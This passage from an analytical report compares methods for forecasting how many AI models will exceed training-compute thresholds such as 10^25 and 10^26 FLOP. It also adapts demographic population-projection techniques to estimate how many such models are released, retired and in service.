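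| Average size in the top band | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Models in the top band | 46 | 4.6 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 32 | 7.8 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 3.2 |

In both cases, the top band gets 90% of the compute, or 9 × 10^26 FLOP. With the lower share, the models in that band each use a tenth as much compute, so the same total trains ten times as many. The number above 10^25 FLOP is only about four times as high because some of these smaller models fall below that threshold. None of them reaches 10^26 FLOP.

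A lower share can therefore raise the count for one threshold and reduce it for another. For a given amount of training compute, the formula gives the highest count when the largest run is about 2.7 times the threshold. In the 2028 forecast, the largest run is far above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so a lower share means more models above those thresholds. But the largest run is only 1.9 times the 10^28 FLOP threshold, so a lower share would mean fewer models above it.

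The largest model share also accounts for much of the width of the published intervals. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are about 0.06 and 0.41. Holding it at 0.06 from 2025 to 2028 gives about 323 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, and holding it at 0.41 gives about 87. The published interval, which also includes uncertainty about growth and the gradient, runs from 103 to 306.

Favouring small shares has a similar effect on the median. If every share between 0.05 and 0.5 were equally likely, the median share would be 0.275 instead of 0.158, and the formula would give about 112 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, about a third fewer. The paper's check against 2020 to 2023 treated all shares in the range as equally likely, so it didn't test the version that produced the forecast.

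### Why frontier-relative counts stay level

Frontier-relative thresholds give very different results. The median number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. The median is 6 to 8 within half an order of magnitude and 20 to 24 within one and a half.

The formula shows why. A frontier-relative threshold moves with the largest run, so M/T never changes. For a threshold d orders of magnitude below the largest run, the yearly count is

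N ≈ d × ln 10 / s

A share of 0.158 gives 7.3 models within half an order of magnitude of the largest run of the year, 14.6 within one and 21.8 within one and a half. These counts are close to the published medians but don't match them exactly, partly because the paper measures distance from the largest model to date instead.

This formula doesn't include total compute, its growth rate or the training share, so a regulator could be wrong about all three and still get roughly the right number of models. But the result is stable only because Kumar and Manning draw the largest model share from the same distribution every year, so its stability isn't evidence that the real share will stay the same.

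The model count depends on the share, as the 2024 figure shows. The simulation has 31 models within one order of magnitude that year, about twice as many as in later years. GPT-4o's training compute is only about 7% of the total that the 4.1x growth rate implies for 2024, and the formula gives 34 models for a share that low. This dependence on the share also makes the later intervals wide. For 2028, the interval is 7 to 35 models.

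Epoch AI instead assumes in its median scenario that the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows 11% a year, reaching 11 in 2030. For the formula to match this, the largest model share would have to fall by about 10% a year. The scenario implies about nine such models in 2028, compared with 15 in the simulation. Epoch AI calls the historical trend weak, and the median since 2010 is only three models a year, so the past doesn't clearly support either assumption.

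### Evidence for the growth rate and training share

The 3.4x growth estimate is weaker for this purpose than the other estimate, but has three times its weight. Dean estimates growth of 3.4x for the leading company and only 2.25x for the world's stock, but Kumar and Manning apply the 3.4x rate to all AI workloads. They treat the leading company's rising share as growth in how much of the world's stock is in use.

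Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the same distinction, estimating that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. A rate of 4.1x is therefore reasonable for a leading lab but too high for the world as a whole, at least in 2025. The higher rate may still be more useful for this count, since the leading labs train most of the models near the frontier. In the formula, each year of growth at 3x instead of 4.1x lowers every later year's count by about two models.

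Some of the growth behind the historical rate of 6.3x may come from better coverage, since the share of notable models with a compute estimate has risen.

Even less evidence supports the training share. Dean calls his breakdown of compute use "a best guess not an informed forecast", and it again describes a single leading company. His 40% covers training runs in general, but the simulation needs the compute that went into released models.

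That share is probably much lower. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI leaves out "derisking runs", the experiments that prepare for a final run. Denain and Wu also used stock-market filings to find the shares for two smaller Chinese developers, which were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These are shares of research and development spending, so the shares of all compute, including compute for serving customers, would be lower still.

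However, the figures measure spending, while the simulation divides FLOP. Chips tend to be less busy during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A final run that takes 10% of the spending may therefore use more than 10% of the FLOP. This could bring the final run's share closer to 40%, but it's unlikely to close the gap.

How much this matters depends on the starting total. The calculation in the table above starts from recorded training compute, so the level of the training share cancels out and only the later drop from 40% to 30% has an effect. A forecaster who started from the world's stock of chips would also need the level. A share of 10% instead of 40% would then make the largest run a quarter as large and reduce each year's count by about nine models, for any threshold still well below the largest run.

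### Few observations and missing models

The historical data give one value of the largest model share for each of seven years, and the paper discards one of these values. The remaining six are too few to show whether the share is falling. The assumption that it will be low from 2025 to 2028 rests mostly on the expectation that more developers will reach the frontier.

Compute may instead be concentrating in fewer companies. Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to use a growing share of the world's AI compute. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% of the total, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's stock grows 3x. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This would not necessarily raise the largest model share, because a company with more compute can train several large models or run more experiments. But it makes it harder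 to assume that the number of frontier developers will rise steadily.

Missing compute estimates also affect the share, mainly when the models are large. Suppose two of the 26 notable 2023 base models without an estimate had each used as much compute as Gemini Ultra. The year's total would rise from 1.35 × 10^26 to 2.35 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest model's share would fall from 37% to 21%. The formula would then give 11 models within one order of magnitude of the largest run instead of six.

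Leaving small models out of the dataset barely changes the largest model share, since they use so little of the compute, but it does affect the allocation gradient. If many are missing, developers used more compute on small models than the data show. The true k would then be lower than the estimate, and there would be more models far below the frontier than the simulation produces.

For this reason, Kumar and Manning describe their counts as generally a lower bound. The undercount grows as the largest training runs move further above a fixed threshold. Under the formula, the largest run by 2028 uses almost 2,000 times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The median of 165 therefore leaves out an unknown number of less prominent models just above that threshold, which would have the same legal status as the models it includes.

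## Counting models by sampling from a distribution of training runs

Kumar and Manning start with a year's compute and work out how many models it would train. Epoch AI's projection of May 2025 starts with a number of models and draws a size for each one from the sizes that developers have chosen in the past. For each year, it goes through these steps:

1. Calculate the largest training run from investment in hardware, the performance that a dollar buys and the length of the run.
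2. Take the historical distribution of model sizes and scale it so that its top matches the largest run.
3. Reshape the distribution so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
4. Project how many notable models will come out that year and draw that many sizes from the distribution.
5. Count the models above each threshold and add them to those from earlier years.

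### The largest run

The first step is to apply the hardware formula, calculating the number of chips from the amount invested. Investment here means the purchase price of the whole cluster, including servers and network equipment, so it is several times higher than the cost of one training run.

Epoch AI starts from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. An H100 with its share of the other equipment costs $24,000 to $48,000. At $36,000 per chip and a realised speed of 4.95 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is half the chip's 16-bit peak, a run of 100 days comes to:

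(3 × 10^9 / 36,000) × (4.95 × 10^14) × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The H100 figures apply to July 2023, because Epoch AI allows ten months for developers to train and release models on a new chip. It expects chips to become 1.4x faster each year and slightly more expensive, so performance per dollar grows 1.3x. Eighteen months of that growth raise the result to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. This match is expected, because Epoch AI chose both the $3 billion and the 100 days with Grok-3 in mind.

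The 10th percentile of training run length stays at 100 days, because competition pushes developers to release models often. The 90th percentile grows 31% a year at first and levels off at about nine months. The median grows about 13% a year.

The median scenario assumes that investment grows about 3x a year. Epoch AI derived this figure from the historical growth in training compute, not from costs. It divided that growth, 4.6x a year, by the growth in performance per dollar and in run length: 4.6 / (1.3 × 1.13) = 3.1. The median scenario therefore extrapolates training compute, and splitting it into three inputs adds no evidence that the trend will continue. The split is more useful in the other two scenarios, where a forecaster can ask what happens if the money runs out.

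The published figures are also not fully consistent. Growth of 3x a year would turn $3 billion into about $730 billion by the start of 2030, but the median scenario has $200 billion, which implies growth of 2.3x a year. Combined with the other two inputs, the 2.3x rate makes the largest run grow 3.4x a year rather than 4.6x and reach about 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030.

### Sizes for the other models

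To get the distribution, Epoch AI fits a log-linear trend to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measures how far each model lies above or below the line. It then shifts and scales these distances so that the largest run equals 1 and a model at 0.01 used a hundredth as much compute. Most models are far smaller than the largest, and only a few are close to it.

Epoch AI pools all 15 years because it found no clear trend in the shape. But the shape varies a good deal from year to year, and using the 2010 shape instead of the 2017 shape can change the projected counts by up to a factor of two.

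The reshaping in step 3 allows for more or less competition at the frontier. Suppose the historical distribution puts 5% of models within a factor of ten of the largest run. A year with 60 notable models would then have three in that range. If the scenario specifies six, the method moves three smaller models into the range and keeps the total at 60.

On average, the number of new models above a threshold is

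n ≈ N × S(T / M)

where N is the number of notable models that year, T the threshold, M the largest run and S(x) the share of models larger than a fraction x of the largest run. Once M is thousands of times larger than T, nearly every notable model is above the threshold. S is then close to 1, and the count can't rise any further unless N does. The budget-division method has no such ceiling. With a largest model share of 0.158, each tenfold increase in the largest run adds about 15 models to the yearly count.

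### Three scenarios

Epoch AI varies three inputs between scenarios. The table shows their values for 2030.

| Input | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |

In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress stops investment soon after developers finish the clusters they are already building. Epoch AI estimates that one of these clusters, due by mid-2026 with 400,000 Nvidia chips, will cost about $17 billion. The aggressive scenario requires investors to expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation within a decade.

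The median projection for the number of notable models continues the 18% annual growth in notable models with a compute estimate. Elsewhere in the same report, Epoch AI gives 140 for 2030 rather than 162, a difference of about one year's growth. The aggressive projection uses the 25% annual growth from 2010 to 2021 and attributes the decline since then entirely to reporting lag. The conservative projection assumes linear growth, with each year's number three or four models higher than the last. Linear growth fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does, but Epoch AI prefers exponential growth for its median because it fits better when the data start in 2000 and because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

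The evidence for the third input is weaker. The median scenario continues the weak 11% growth trend for models near the frontier, and the conservative scenario uses the historical median of three. The aggressive scenario puts 18% of all notable models near the frontier, a share chosen mainly to match a forecast that Epoch AI staff made in July 2024. Their 90th percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026.

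### Results to 2030

The projected totals above 10^26 FLOP refer to the start of each year.

| Start of | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | | 10 | |
| 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2028 | | 80 | |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median total triples during 2026 but grows only about 1.7x a year from 2028 to 2030. Much of this slowdown comes from the ceiling in the formula. The scenario assumes 18% annual growth from 61 notable models in 2025, which gives about 72 in 2026 and about 218 in 2028 and 2029 combined. New models above 10^26 FLOP make up 28% of notable models in 2026 and 71% in 2028 and 2029. By then the largest run is far above the threshold, and the count depends mostly on the number of notable models.

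For 10^27 FLOP, the median path starts about a year later and passes 100 models by 2030. The first model above 10^28 appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative one.

### What the 80% intervals leave out

Epoch AI's 80% intervals reflect uncertainty only in performance per dollar, run length and the distribution of sizes. The interval around 235 therefore depends on the largest cluster costing $200 billion, although the scenarios allow costs from $30 billion to $1 trillion. It also depends on the number of notable models and the number near the frontier both following their median paths.

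It would also be wrong to treat 61 to 528 as a confidence interval, because each outer scenario sets all three inputs to an extreme at once. If each low value had a one-in-ten chance and the inputs were independent, the chance of getting all three would be one in a thousand. The inputs probably aren't independent, since a collapse in investment would also leave fewer developers at the frontier, but nobody has estimated how strongly they are correlated. Epoch AI says only that the conservative combination is plausible, not necessarily likely.

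None of the scenarios includes the effects of regulation, war or natural disaster on the number of models. They also omit models that never meet the notability criteria, and the number omitted grows as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. In the median scenario, the largest run is about 2,400 times the 10^26 FLOP threshold by the start of 2030.

### The power check

The scenarios set the cost of only one cluster, so Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply all the projected runs. It added up the FLOP of every model in a year, calculated how many of the best available chips would have to run all year to produce that total, and multiplied by the power per chip to get the total power needed.

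For 2026, the median scenario needs about 1 gigawatt (GW) and the aggressive one about 5 GW. AI data centres had an estimated capacity of 11 GW in 2024, which is enough for either. By 2030, the median scenario needs about 50 GW and the aggressive one about 700 GW, while Epoch AI expected total AI capacity to be around 100 GW.

Epoch AI reached these figures after lowering its assumptions. In its first versions, the largest cluster cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. If power rises in proportion to spending, those clusters would have needed about 75 GW and 1,400 GW. The aggressive scenario exceeded even the highest outside estimate of AI power demand, so Epoch AI halved that scenario's investment until it only just fit within the estimate.

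The aggressive scenario may still need more power than AI data centres will have. Epoch AI puts the top of the range in a report by the research organisation RAND at 327 GW in one place and at around 700 GW in another. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also gives RAND's figure as up to 327 GW by 2030. If 327 GW is correct, the scenario needs twice as much power for training as all AI data centres would have. The scenario also implies $13 trillion of hardware, more than a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

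This kind of check can rule out a scenario, and lowering the aggressive one was sensible. Passing the check is much weaker evidence for a scenario. The median scenario passes if half of all AI power goes to the final training runs of notable models, which is a generous allowance. If research and development used half of the 100 GW and final runs took a tenth of that, in line with OpenAI's spending in 2024, the runs would have 5 GW, a tenth of what the median scenario needs. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute also probably goes to companies other than the frontier labs.

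The scenario's power draw for a single run also looks high. Its total training compute is about five times that of its largest run, so that run would account for 10 of the 50 GW, averaged over a year. The largest run lengthens to about 184 days by 2030, so it would draw about 20 GW while it lasts. In a later paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

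The power capacity of AI data centres has grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 29.6 GW in 2025, and growth of only about 1.4x a year from there would bring it to 100 GW by the start of 2030.

The check is even less useful for testing the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, because nearly all the power goes to the few largest runs. Another 200 models just above the threshold would almost double the headline count but raise the median scenario's training compute in 2030 by less than 2%, which is too little to notice in the power total.

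### Newer figures for the inputs

Epoch AI does not seem to have revised the projection. The recent entries in its list of research on scaling, which run to November 2026, include no new version. It has published newer figures for several of the inputs, though, and some would raise the projection while others would lower it.

The projection assumed that performance per dollar would grow 1.3x a year, below the 1.49x on Epoch AI's dashboard. By 2030, the higher rate would double the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI also now estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, above the projection's 90th percentile, and expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A run of 8.6 months in 2030 would use 1.4 times as much compute as the median run of 184 days. Together, the two changes would almost triple the compute of the largest run for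 the same money.

Direct measurements of spending show a lower trend than the derived one. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled each year. At that rate, $3 billion would grow to $96 billion by the start of 2030, about half the median assumption, though the newsletter forecasts that the largest supercomputer of 2030 will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecasts investments of that size, and models with 1,000 times the compute of today's largest.

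The number of notable models is the more serious problem. Stanford HAI counts 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, using a copy of Epoch AI's data from February 2026. Reporting lag must account for some of the decline, and the count isn't limited to base models with compute estimates, as the projection is. Still, 18% annual growth from 119 would have given 166 in 2025. If the projection held the yearly number at its 2025 level of 61 and kept the same share of models above 10^26 FLOP for each year, the median total at the start of 2030 would be about 150 instead of 235.

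### Comparison with the budget-division method

Kumar and Manning report totals for the end of each year, while Epoch AI reports them for the start. Their 2028 totals for models above 10^26 FLOP, 81 and 80 respectively, are therefore a year apart. The next table puts both projections on the same dates. The last figure for budget division extends the short formula by one year, assuming the same growth and training share.

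| End of | Sampling, median | Budget division, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | | 81 (45–148) |
| 2029 | 235 | about 123 |

The medians are close until the end of 2026. A year later the sampling method gives 1.7 times as many models, and by the end of 2029 almost twice as many.

Budget division starts from the total compute, the largest run's share of it and how the rest divides by size, and calculates the number of models. Sampling calculates the total compute from the largest run, the number of notable models and the number near the frontier. One method's inputs can therefore be compared with the other's outputs. Their figures for total compute are fairly close, at about five times the largest run in sampling's median scenario and 6.3 times in budget division when the largest run has its median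 share.

The two methods differ more on the number of models near the frontier than on the total above 10^26 FLOP. In 2026, sampling adds 20 models above that threshold and budget division adds 17. But Epoch AI's growth rate implies only about seven models within a factor of ten of that year's largest run, while Kumar and Manning forecast about 15.

The later gap comes from smaller models. In 2028 and 2029 together, sampling adds about 155 models above 10^26 FLOP, of which about 19 are near the frontier and about 136 are smaller. Budget division adds about 76, of which about 29 are near the frontier and about 47 are smaller. Budget division with a gradient of 1 puts about the same number of models in every size band. In the sampling projection, the number of notable models grows 18% a year but the number near the frontier grows only 11%, so the smaller bands gain models faster.

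Even where the medians agree, they only weakly confirm each other. Both methods use Epoch AI's data on notable models, so any model missing from that data is missing from both, and if benchmark scores overstate the compute of closed models, both counts are likely to be too high. The two forecasts also share people and assumptions. Most of Kumar and Manning's growth rate comes from Dean's hardware forecast, and Dean commented on a draft of Epoch AI's report. Both projections start with only one or two known models above 10^26 FLOP and assume that compute keeps growing by a large factor every year, so they have little room to differ in the first year or two.

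For the end of 2029, the choice between forecasts of about 120 and 235 models depends mainly on whether the number of mid-sized notable models keeps growing. Recent counts support the lower forecast, at least for models that meet Epoch AI's criteria.

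## Using population forecasting methods for AI models

Both count projections add up every model that developers have released above a threshold, including those they have since withdrawn, so the total can only rise. A regulator can't use it to work out how many large models are in service at a given time, and the total also omits models the database hasn't recorded yet. Demographers face similar problems when they forecast human populations, and some of their methods carry over to AI models.

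### Births, deaths and age groups

Population forecasts start from the demographic balancing equation, given here as in Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*:

population next period = population now + births − deaths + immigrants − emigrants

The equation is true by definition, so forecasting with it requires estimates of the four flows. Births and deaths depend heavily on age, so most official projections since the 1940s have used the cohort-component method, which applies the equation to each age group separately. A cohort is everyone born in the same period. At each step, the survivors of every cohort move up one age group, and all births form a new youngest cohort.

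Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, write the method as a matrix calculation:

n(t+1) = P(t) × n(t) + m(t)

Here n(t) lists the number of people in each age group, m(t) is net migration and P(t) is a table of birth and survival rates. The example below uses invented rates, counts only women and moves forward 20 years at a time.

| | From under 20 | From 20–39 | From 40 and over |
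|---|---|---|---|
| To under 20 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| To 20–39 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| To 40 and over | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The top row gives the number of surviving daughters per woman, and the other rows give the share of each group that survives. Suppose the three groups start with 100, 100 and 120 women and nobody migrates. Twenty years later there are 0.1 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 80 in the youngest group, 98 in the middle one and 0.95 × 100 + 0.5 × 120 = 155 in the oldest. The total has risen from 320 to 333, even though these women have too few daughters to replace themselves. After another 20 years it falls to 326, a decline that someone extrapolating only the total would have missed.

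### Releases and retirements

No one seems to have published a cohort-component projection of AI models. The demographer David Swanson recently used a closely related method to project human extinction, but he does not appear to have applied it to AI. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) concerns robots and cites work on logistic growth, in which a population levels off as it nears a limit. In the formal model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI instances have offspring and go through several generations for each human generation. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) takes the idea of a cohort from epidemiology. It follows a group of AI agents over time to study their behaviour rather than their numbers, much as the Nurses' Health Study has followed American nurses since 1976.

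The mapping used here is therefore only an illustration:

| Human population | AI models |
|---|---|
| Birth | Release |
| Death | Retirement |
| Birth cohort | Models released in the same year |
| State, such as region of residence | Compute band |
| Immigration | Entry into the count of a model that isn't new |

Under this mapping, immigration includes Epoch AI adding an old model to its database or raising an estimate past a threshold, and a developer training an existing model further. A downward revision would count as emigration.

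The largest difference from a human population is in the top row of the matrix, which holds the birth rates. Human births depend on how many people there are, but the number of new AI models depends on money, chips and company plans. A developer with ten old models doesn't necessarily release more new ones than a developer with two. The birth rates are therefore zero, and the number of new releases has to come from a separate forecast.

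As an example, suppose models are split into two bands, with the top band containing those within a factor of ten of the largest run and the second containing those between 10 and 100 times smaller. If the largest run grows 4.6x a year, every existing model falls another 0.66 orders of magnitude behind it each year. If models are spread evenly across each band on a log scale, about two-thirds of them drop into the next band down each year. The example also assumes that developers retire 30% of all models each year.

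| | From top band | From second band |
|---|---|---|
| To top band | 0.24 | 0 |
| To second band | 0.46 | 0.24 |

If there are 20 models in the top band and 25 in the second, and developers release 15 new ones in each, the next year's figures are 0.24 × 20 + 15, or about 20, and 0.46 × 20 + 0.24 × 25 + 15, or about 30. (Fifteen a year is close to Kumar and Manning's forecast for the top band.)

This matrix keeps 24% of the models that are still in the top band after a year, even though all of them are in the band's lowest third and will leave during the following year. Demographers track cohorts to avoid this kind of error. In the long run, the matrix gives 19.7 models in the top band, while tracking each release year separately gives 18.6. The difference is small here, but it grows when the frontier moves slowly and models stay in a band for several years.

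### Correcting recent years for late entries

New models can take months or years to enter Epoch AI's database, which makes recent release years look smaller than they are. A tool called the cohort change ratio can correct for this. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, define it as the size of a cohort at the latest count divided by its size at the count before:

CCR = (people aged x at time t) / (people aged x − k at time t − k)

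The Hamilton-Perry method projects a population from two counts by age, without separate records of deaths or migration. If a country had 1,000 people aged 20 to 24 in 2020 and 970 aged 25 to 29 in 2025, the ratio of the second count to the first is 0.97. Multiplying the number of people aged 20 to 24 in 2025 by 0.97 gives a projection of the number aged 25 to 29 in 2030. For the world as a whole, every ratio is below 1 because nobody can immigrate.

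For a database of AI models, the two counts come from copies saved a year apart, and late entries usually raise the ratio above 1. The figures below are invented.

| Released in | First yearly count | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50 | 70 | 77 |
| 2023 | 60 | 87 | 96 |
| 2024 | 70 | 95 | |
| 2025 | 80 | | |

The three earlier cohorts grew from a total of 180 models at their first count to 252 at their second, a ratio of 1.4. The two oldest grew from 157 at their second count to 173 at their third, a ratio of 1.1. Applying these ratios to the 2025 cohort gives an estimate of 80 × 1.4 = 112 models at its second count and 80 × 1.4 × 1.1 = 123 at its third. The estimate for the 2024 cohort at its third count is 95 × 1.1, or about 105.

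In the latest copy of this database, releases seem to have fallen by 16% between 2024 and 2025, from 95 to 80. After the correction, they rose by 18%.

The same arithmetic helps with a disagreement over whether growth in the number of notable models has slowed. Stanford HAI's February 2026 counts were 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, whereas growth of 18% a year from 2023 would have given 140 for 2024 and 166 for 2025. To match that trend, late entries would have to raise the 2025 count about 1.7-fold, which is high but conceivable for a first count. The 2024 count would still have to grow 1.4-fold, although it is a second count and should already include most late entries. Unless Epoch AI adds old models unusually slowly, some of the slowdown is probably real.

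Finding the actual ratios would take several saved copies of the database, made under the same rules. Epoch AI's stricter citation rule for notable models, for example, would lower a ratio that spans the change. The timing of the copies also matters because Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week but adds many of the less prominent ones during periodic literature reviews. A review that falls between two copies raises the ratio for that year and probably lowers it for the next. Swanson and Tayman warn that the Hamilton-Perry method can give unreasonably high results for fast-growing places, and it would do the same for a database that has just widened its search.

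Large and small models also need separate ratios. The earlier count included 24 models above 10^25 FLOP released by about mid-February 2025, while Epoch AI's June list included 22 for the same period, a ratio of 0.92. Multiplying the earlier count by 1.4 would have moved it further from the June figure.

Even a correct ratio gives only a rough estimate for a small group. If a year's first count has 10 frontier models and the ratio is 1.4, the best guess is four late entries. If late entries arrive independently, the number could easily be anywhere from one to eight.

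### How long a model stays near the frontier

A model's training compute is usually fixed at release, so it never falls back below an absolute threshold. It does leave a frontier-relative band as larger runs overtake it. A model that starts at a fraction f of the largest run stays within d orders of magnitude of it for

t = ln(f × 10^d) / ln g

where g is the yearly growth factor of the largest run. For the largest model itself, f is 1. At 4.6x a year, it falls one order of magnitude behind after 2.303 / 1.526, or about 1.5 years. The time is 1.8 years at Sharma's rate of 3.5x, 1.6 years at 4.2x and 2.5 years at 2.5x. A model that starts at a fifth of the largest run has much less time, about five and a half months at 4.6x.

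Slower growth at the frontier leaves more models near it. Suppose developers release 15 models a year within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run, and retire none. If the largest run grows 4.6x a year, about 20 models are within that range at the end of a year: 15 new ones and 5 from the year before. If it grows 2.5x a year, there are about 27, including 12 from the previous two years. A regulator that sets its threshold relative to the largest run could therefore have more models above the threshold after a slowdown, even if developers release no more than before.

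The frontier moves in jumps, and one large training run can push several models out of the band on the same day. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 raised the band's lower edge to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. That removed GPT-4 after 23 months in the band, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25, after only nine and seven months. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25, stayed in. Grok 4 then raised the edge to 5 × 10^25, so whether Gemini 1.0 Ultra still counted depended on how Epoch AI rounded its estimates.

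Smooth growth of 4.6x would have pushed Grok-3 out of the band in August 2026. But Grok-3 leaves the band only when a training run exceeds 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and the largest known run in July 2026 was still Grok 4. Without newer estimates, models seem to stay near the frontier longer than they really do.

### How many models are in service

When releases and lifespans are steady, the size of a population is the number of births a year times the average lifespan:

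models in service = releases per year × average lifespan in years

Two studies from 2026 measure how long AI models last, but define lifespan differently. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) defines it as how long a model's scientific use stays above half its peak. The study covers 62 language models and about 108,500 papers that cite them. It used a classifier to sort the citations, and counted a citation as use only if the paper used the model to produce its results.

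Scientists' use of a model rises, peaks and then declines. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models released in 2019, 2.0 years for 2022 models and 1.5 years for 2023 models. Each later release year is associated with a 23% shorter lifespan.

Trišović fits a quadratic curve to the use of models from each release year, with each model's use scaled so that its busiest year equals 1. If the fitted curve also peaks at about 1, it stays above half that height for 2 × √(0.5 / b) years, where b measures how sharply the curve bends. The lifespan is then about 5.8 years for 2019 models (b = 0.06) and 2.1 years for 2023 models (b = 0.45). This is a fall of 22% a year, close to Trišović's own estimate from individual models.

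Some of this shortening may come from which models were included. Trišović leaves out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, because their peak is unknown. Among recent releases, the excluded models are likely to be the longest-lived. The result held up when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models, but extending the trend would still be unwise, since a 23% annual decline would give a model released in 2030 a lifespan of four months.

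Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, instead treats a model as retired when its provider shuts it down and requests to it start to fail. Pairing Kim's shutdown dates with release dates gives the time in service for five models on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Released | Shutdown | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 (scheduled) | 43 |
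| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 (scheduled) | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |

The average is 21 months. Kim also cites trackers that put current lifecycles at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24. The 6-to-12-month range seems too short for large models after full release, since only Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within it. Developers retire previews sooner. For example, OpenAI shut down o1-preview after about ten months.

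The average lifespan of retired models underestimates how long models last, because it leaves out those still running. Demographers avoid this bias by dividing the number of deaths by the total time that everyone, dead or alive, has spent at risk. The five retired models in the table were in service for a total of 106 months. If five others had each run for 12 months without retiring, there would be five retirements in 166 months of service. Assuming a constant risk of retirement, the estimated average lifespan would be 33 months instead of 21.

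Each definition gives a different number of models in service. The table assumes 24 releases a year above 10^25 FLOP, the rate in the first half of 2025.

| Meaning of lifespan | Years | Models in service |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle reported by trackers | 0.5 to 1 | 12 to 24 |
| Release to shutdown, five models | 1.8 | 42 |
| Scientific use above half its peak, 2023 releases | 2.1 | 50 |

At that release rate, the cumulative total would have been about 65 in October 2026. Between a fifth and three-quarters of those models would still be in service, depending on the definition of "in service".

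Shutdown dates can serve as retirement dates for models that customers can reach only through a provider, but not for models with open weights, such as Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone with a copy can keep running. A measure of use covers both kinds, but scientific papers are a narrow sample of users, and most of the release years that Trišović studied came before the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Variants also complicate the use of shutdown dates. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, shutting down o1 doesn't retire the underlying model under Epoch AI's counting rule.

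Multiplying a model's lifespan by the latest year's releases overestimates the number of models in service when releases are growing, because fewer models were released in earlier years. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 34 in 2028. Multiplying 34 by a lifespan of 1.77 years gives 60 models in service at the end of 2028, while adding all the 2028 releases to 77% of those from 2027 gives 52. Kumar and Manning's cumulative total for the same date is 81.

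### Simulating future rates

The cohort-component method is only arithmetic, and most of the uncertainty comes from the future rates. Until 2015 the United Nations dealt with this by publishing three versions of its projections. The high and low versions added or subtracted half a child per woman in every country and period. None had a probability attached, and neither do Epoch AI's conservative, median and aggressive scenarios.

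The UN now simulates the rates. Its method starts with two statistical models, one for fertility (the average number of children per woman) and one for life expectancy. Raftery and colleagues describe the steps in an early version that covered 159 countries:

1. Simulate 2,000 possible paths of fertility and 2,000 of life expectancy for each country to 2100.
2. Convert each path into birth and death rates by age.
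3. Run the cohort-component calculation once for each pair of paths.
4. Read the median and the prediction interval from the 2,000 resulting populations.

Each path combines a general pattern with random shocks. Fertility typically falls from a high level, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, and later recovers a little. For countries in the recovery phase, Raftery and colleagues use this equation:

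next fertility = 2.1 + 0.89 × (current fertility − 2.1) + random shock

The shock has a standard deviation of 0.10. A country at 1.5 children per woman has an expected rate of 1.57 five years later, with a 90% range from about 1.40 to 1.73. Each simulated value then becomes the starting point for the next step, so the paths spread out over time. A later version gave a median world population of 11.2 billion in 2100, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 13.2 billion.

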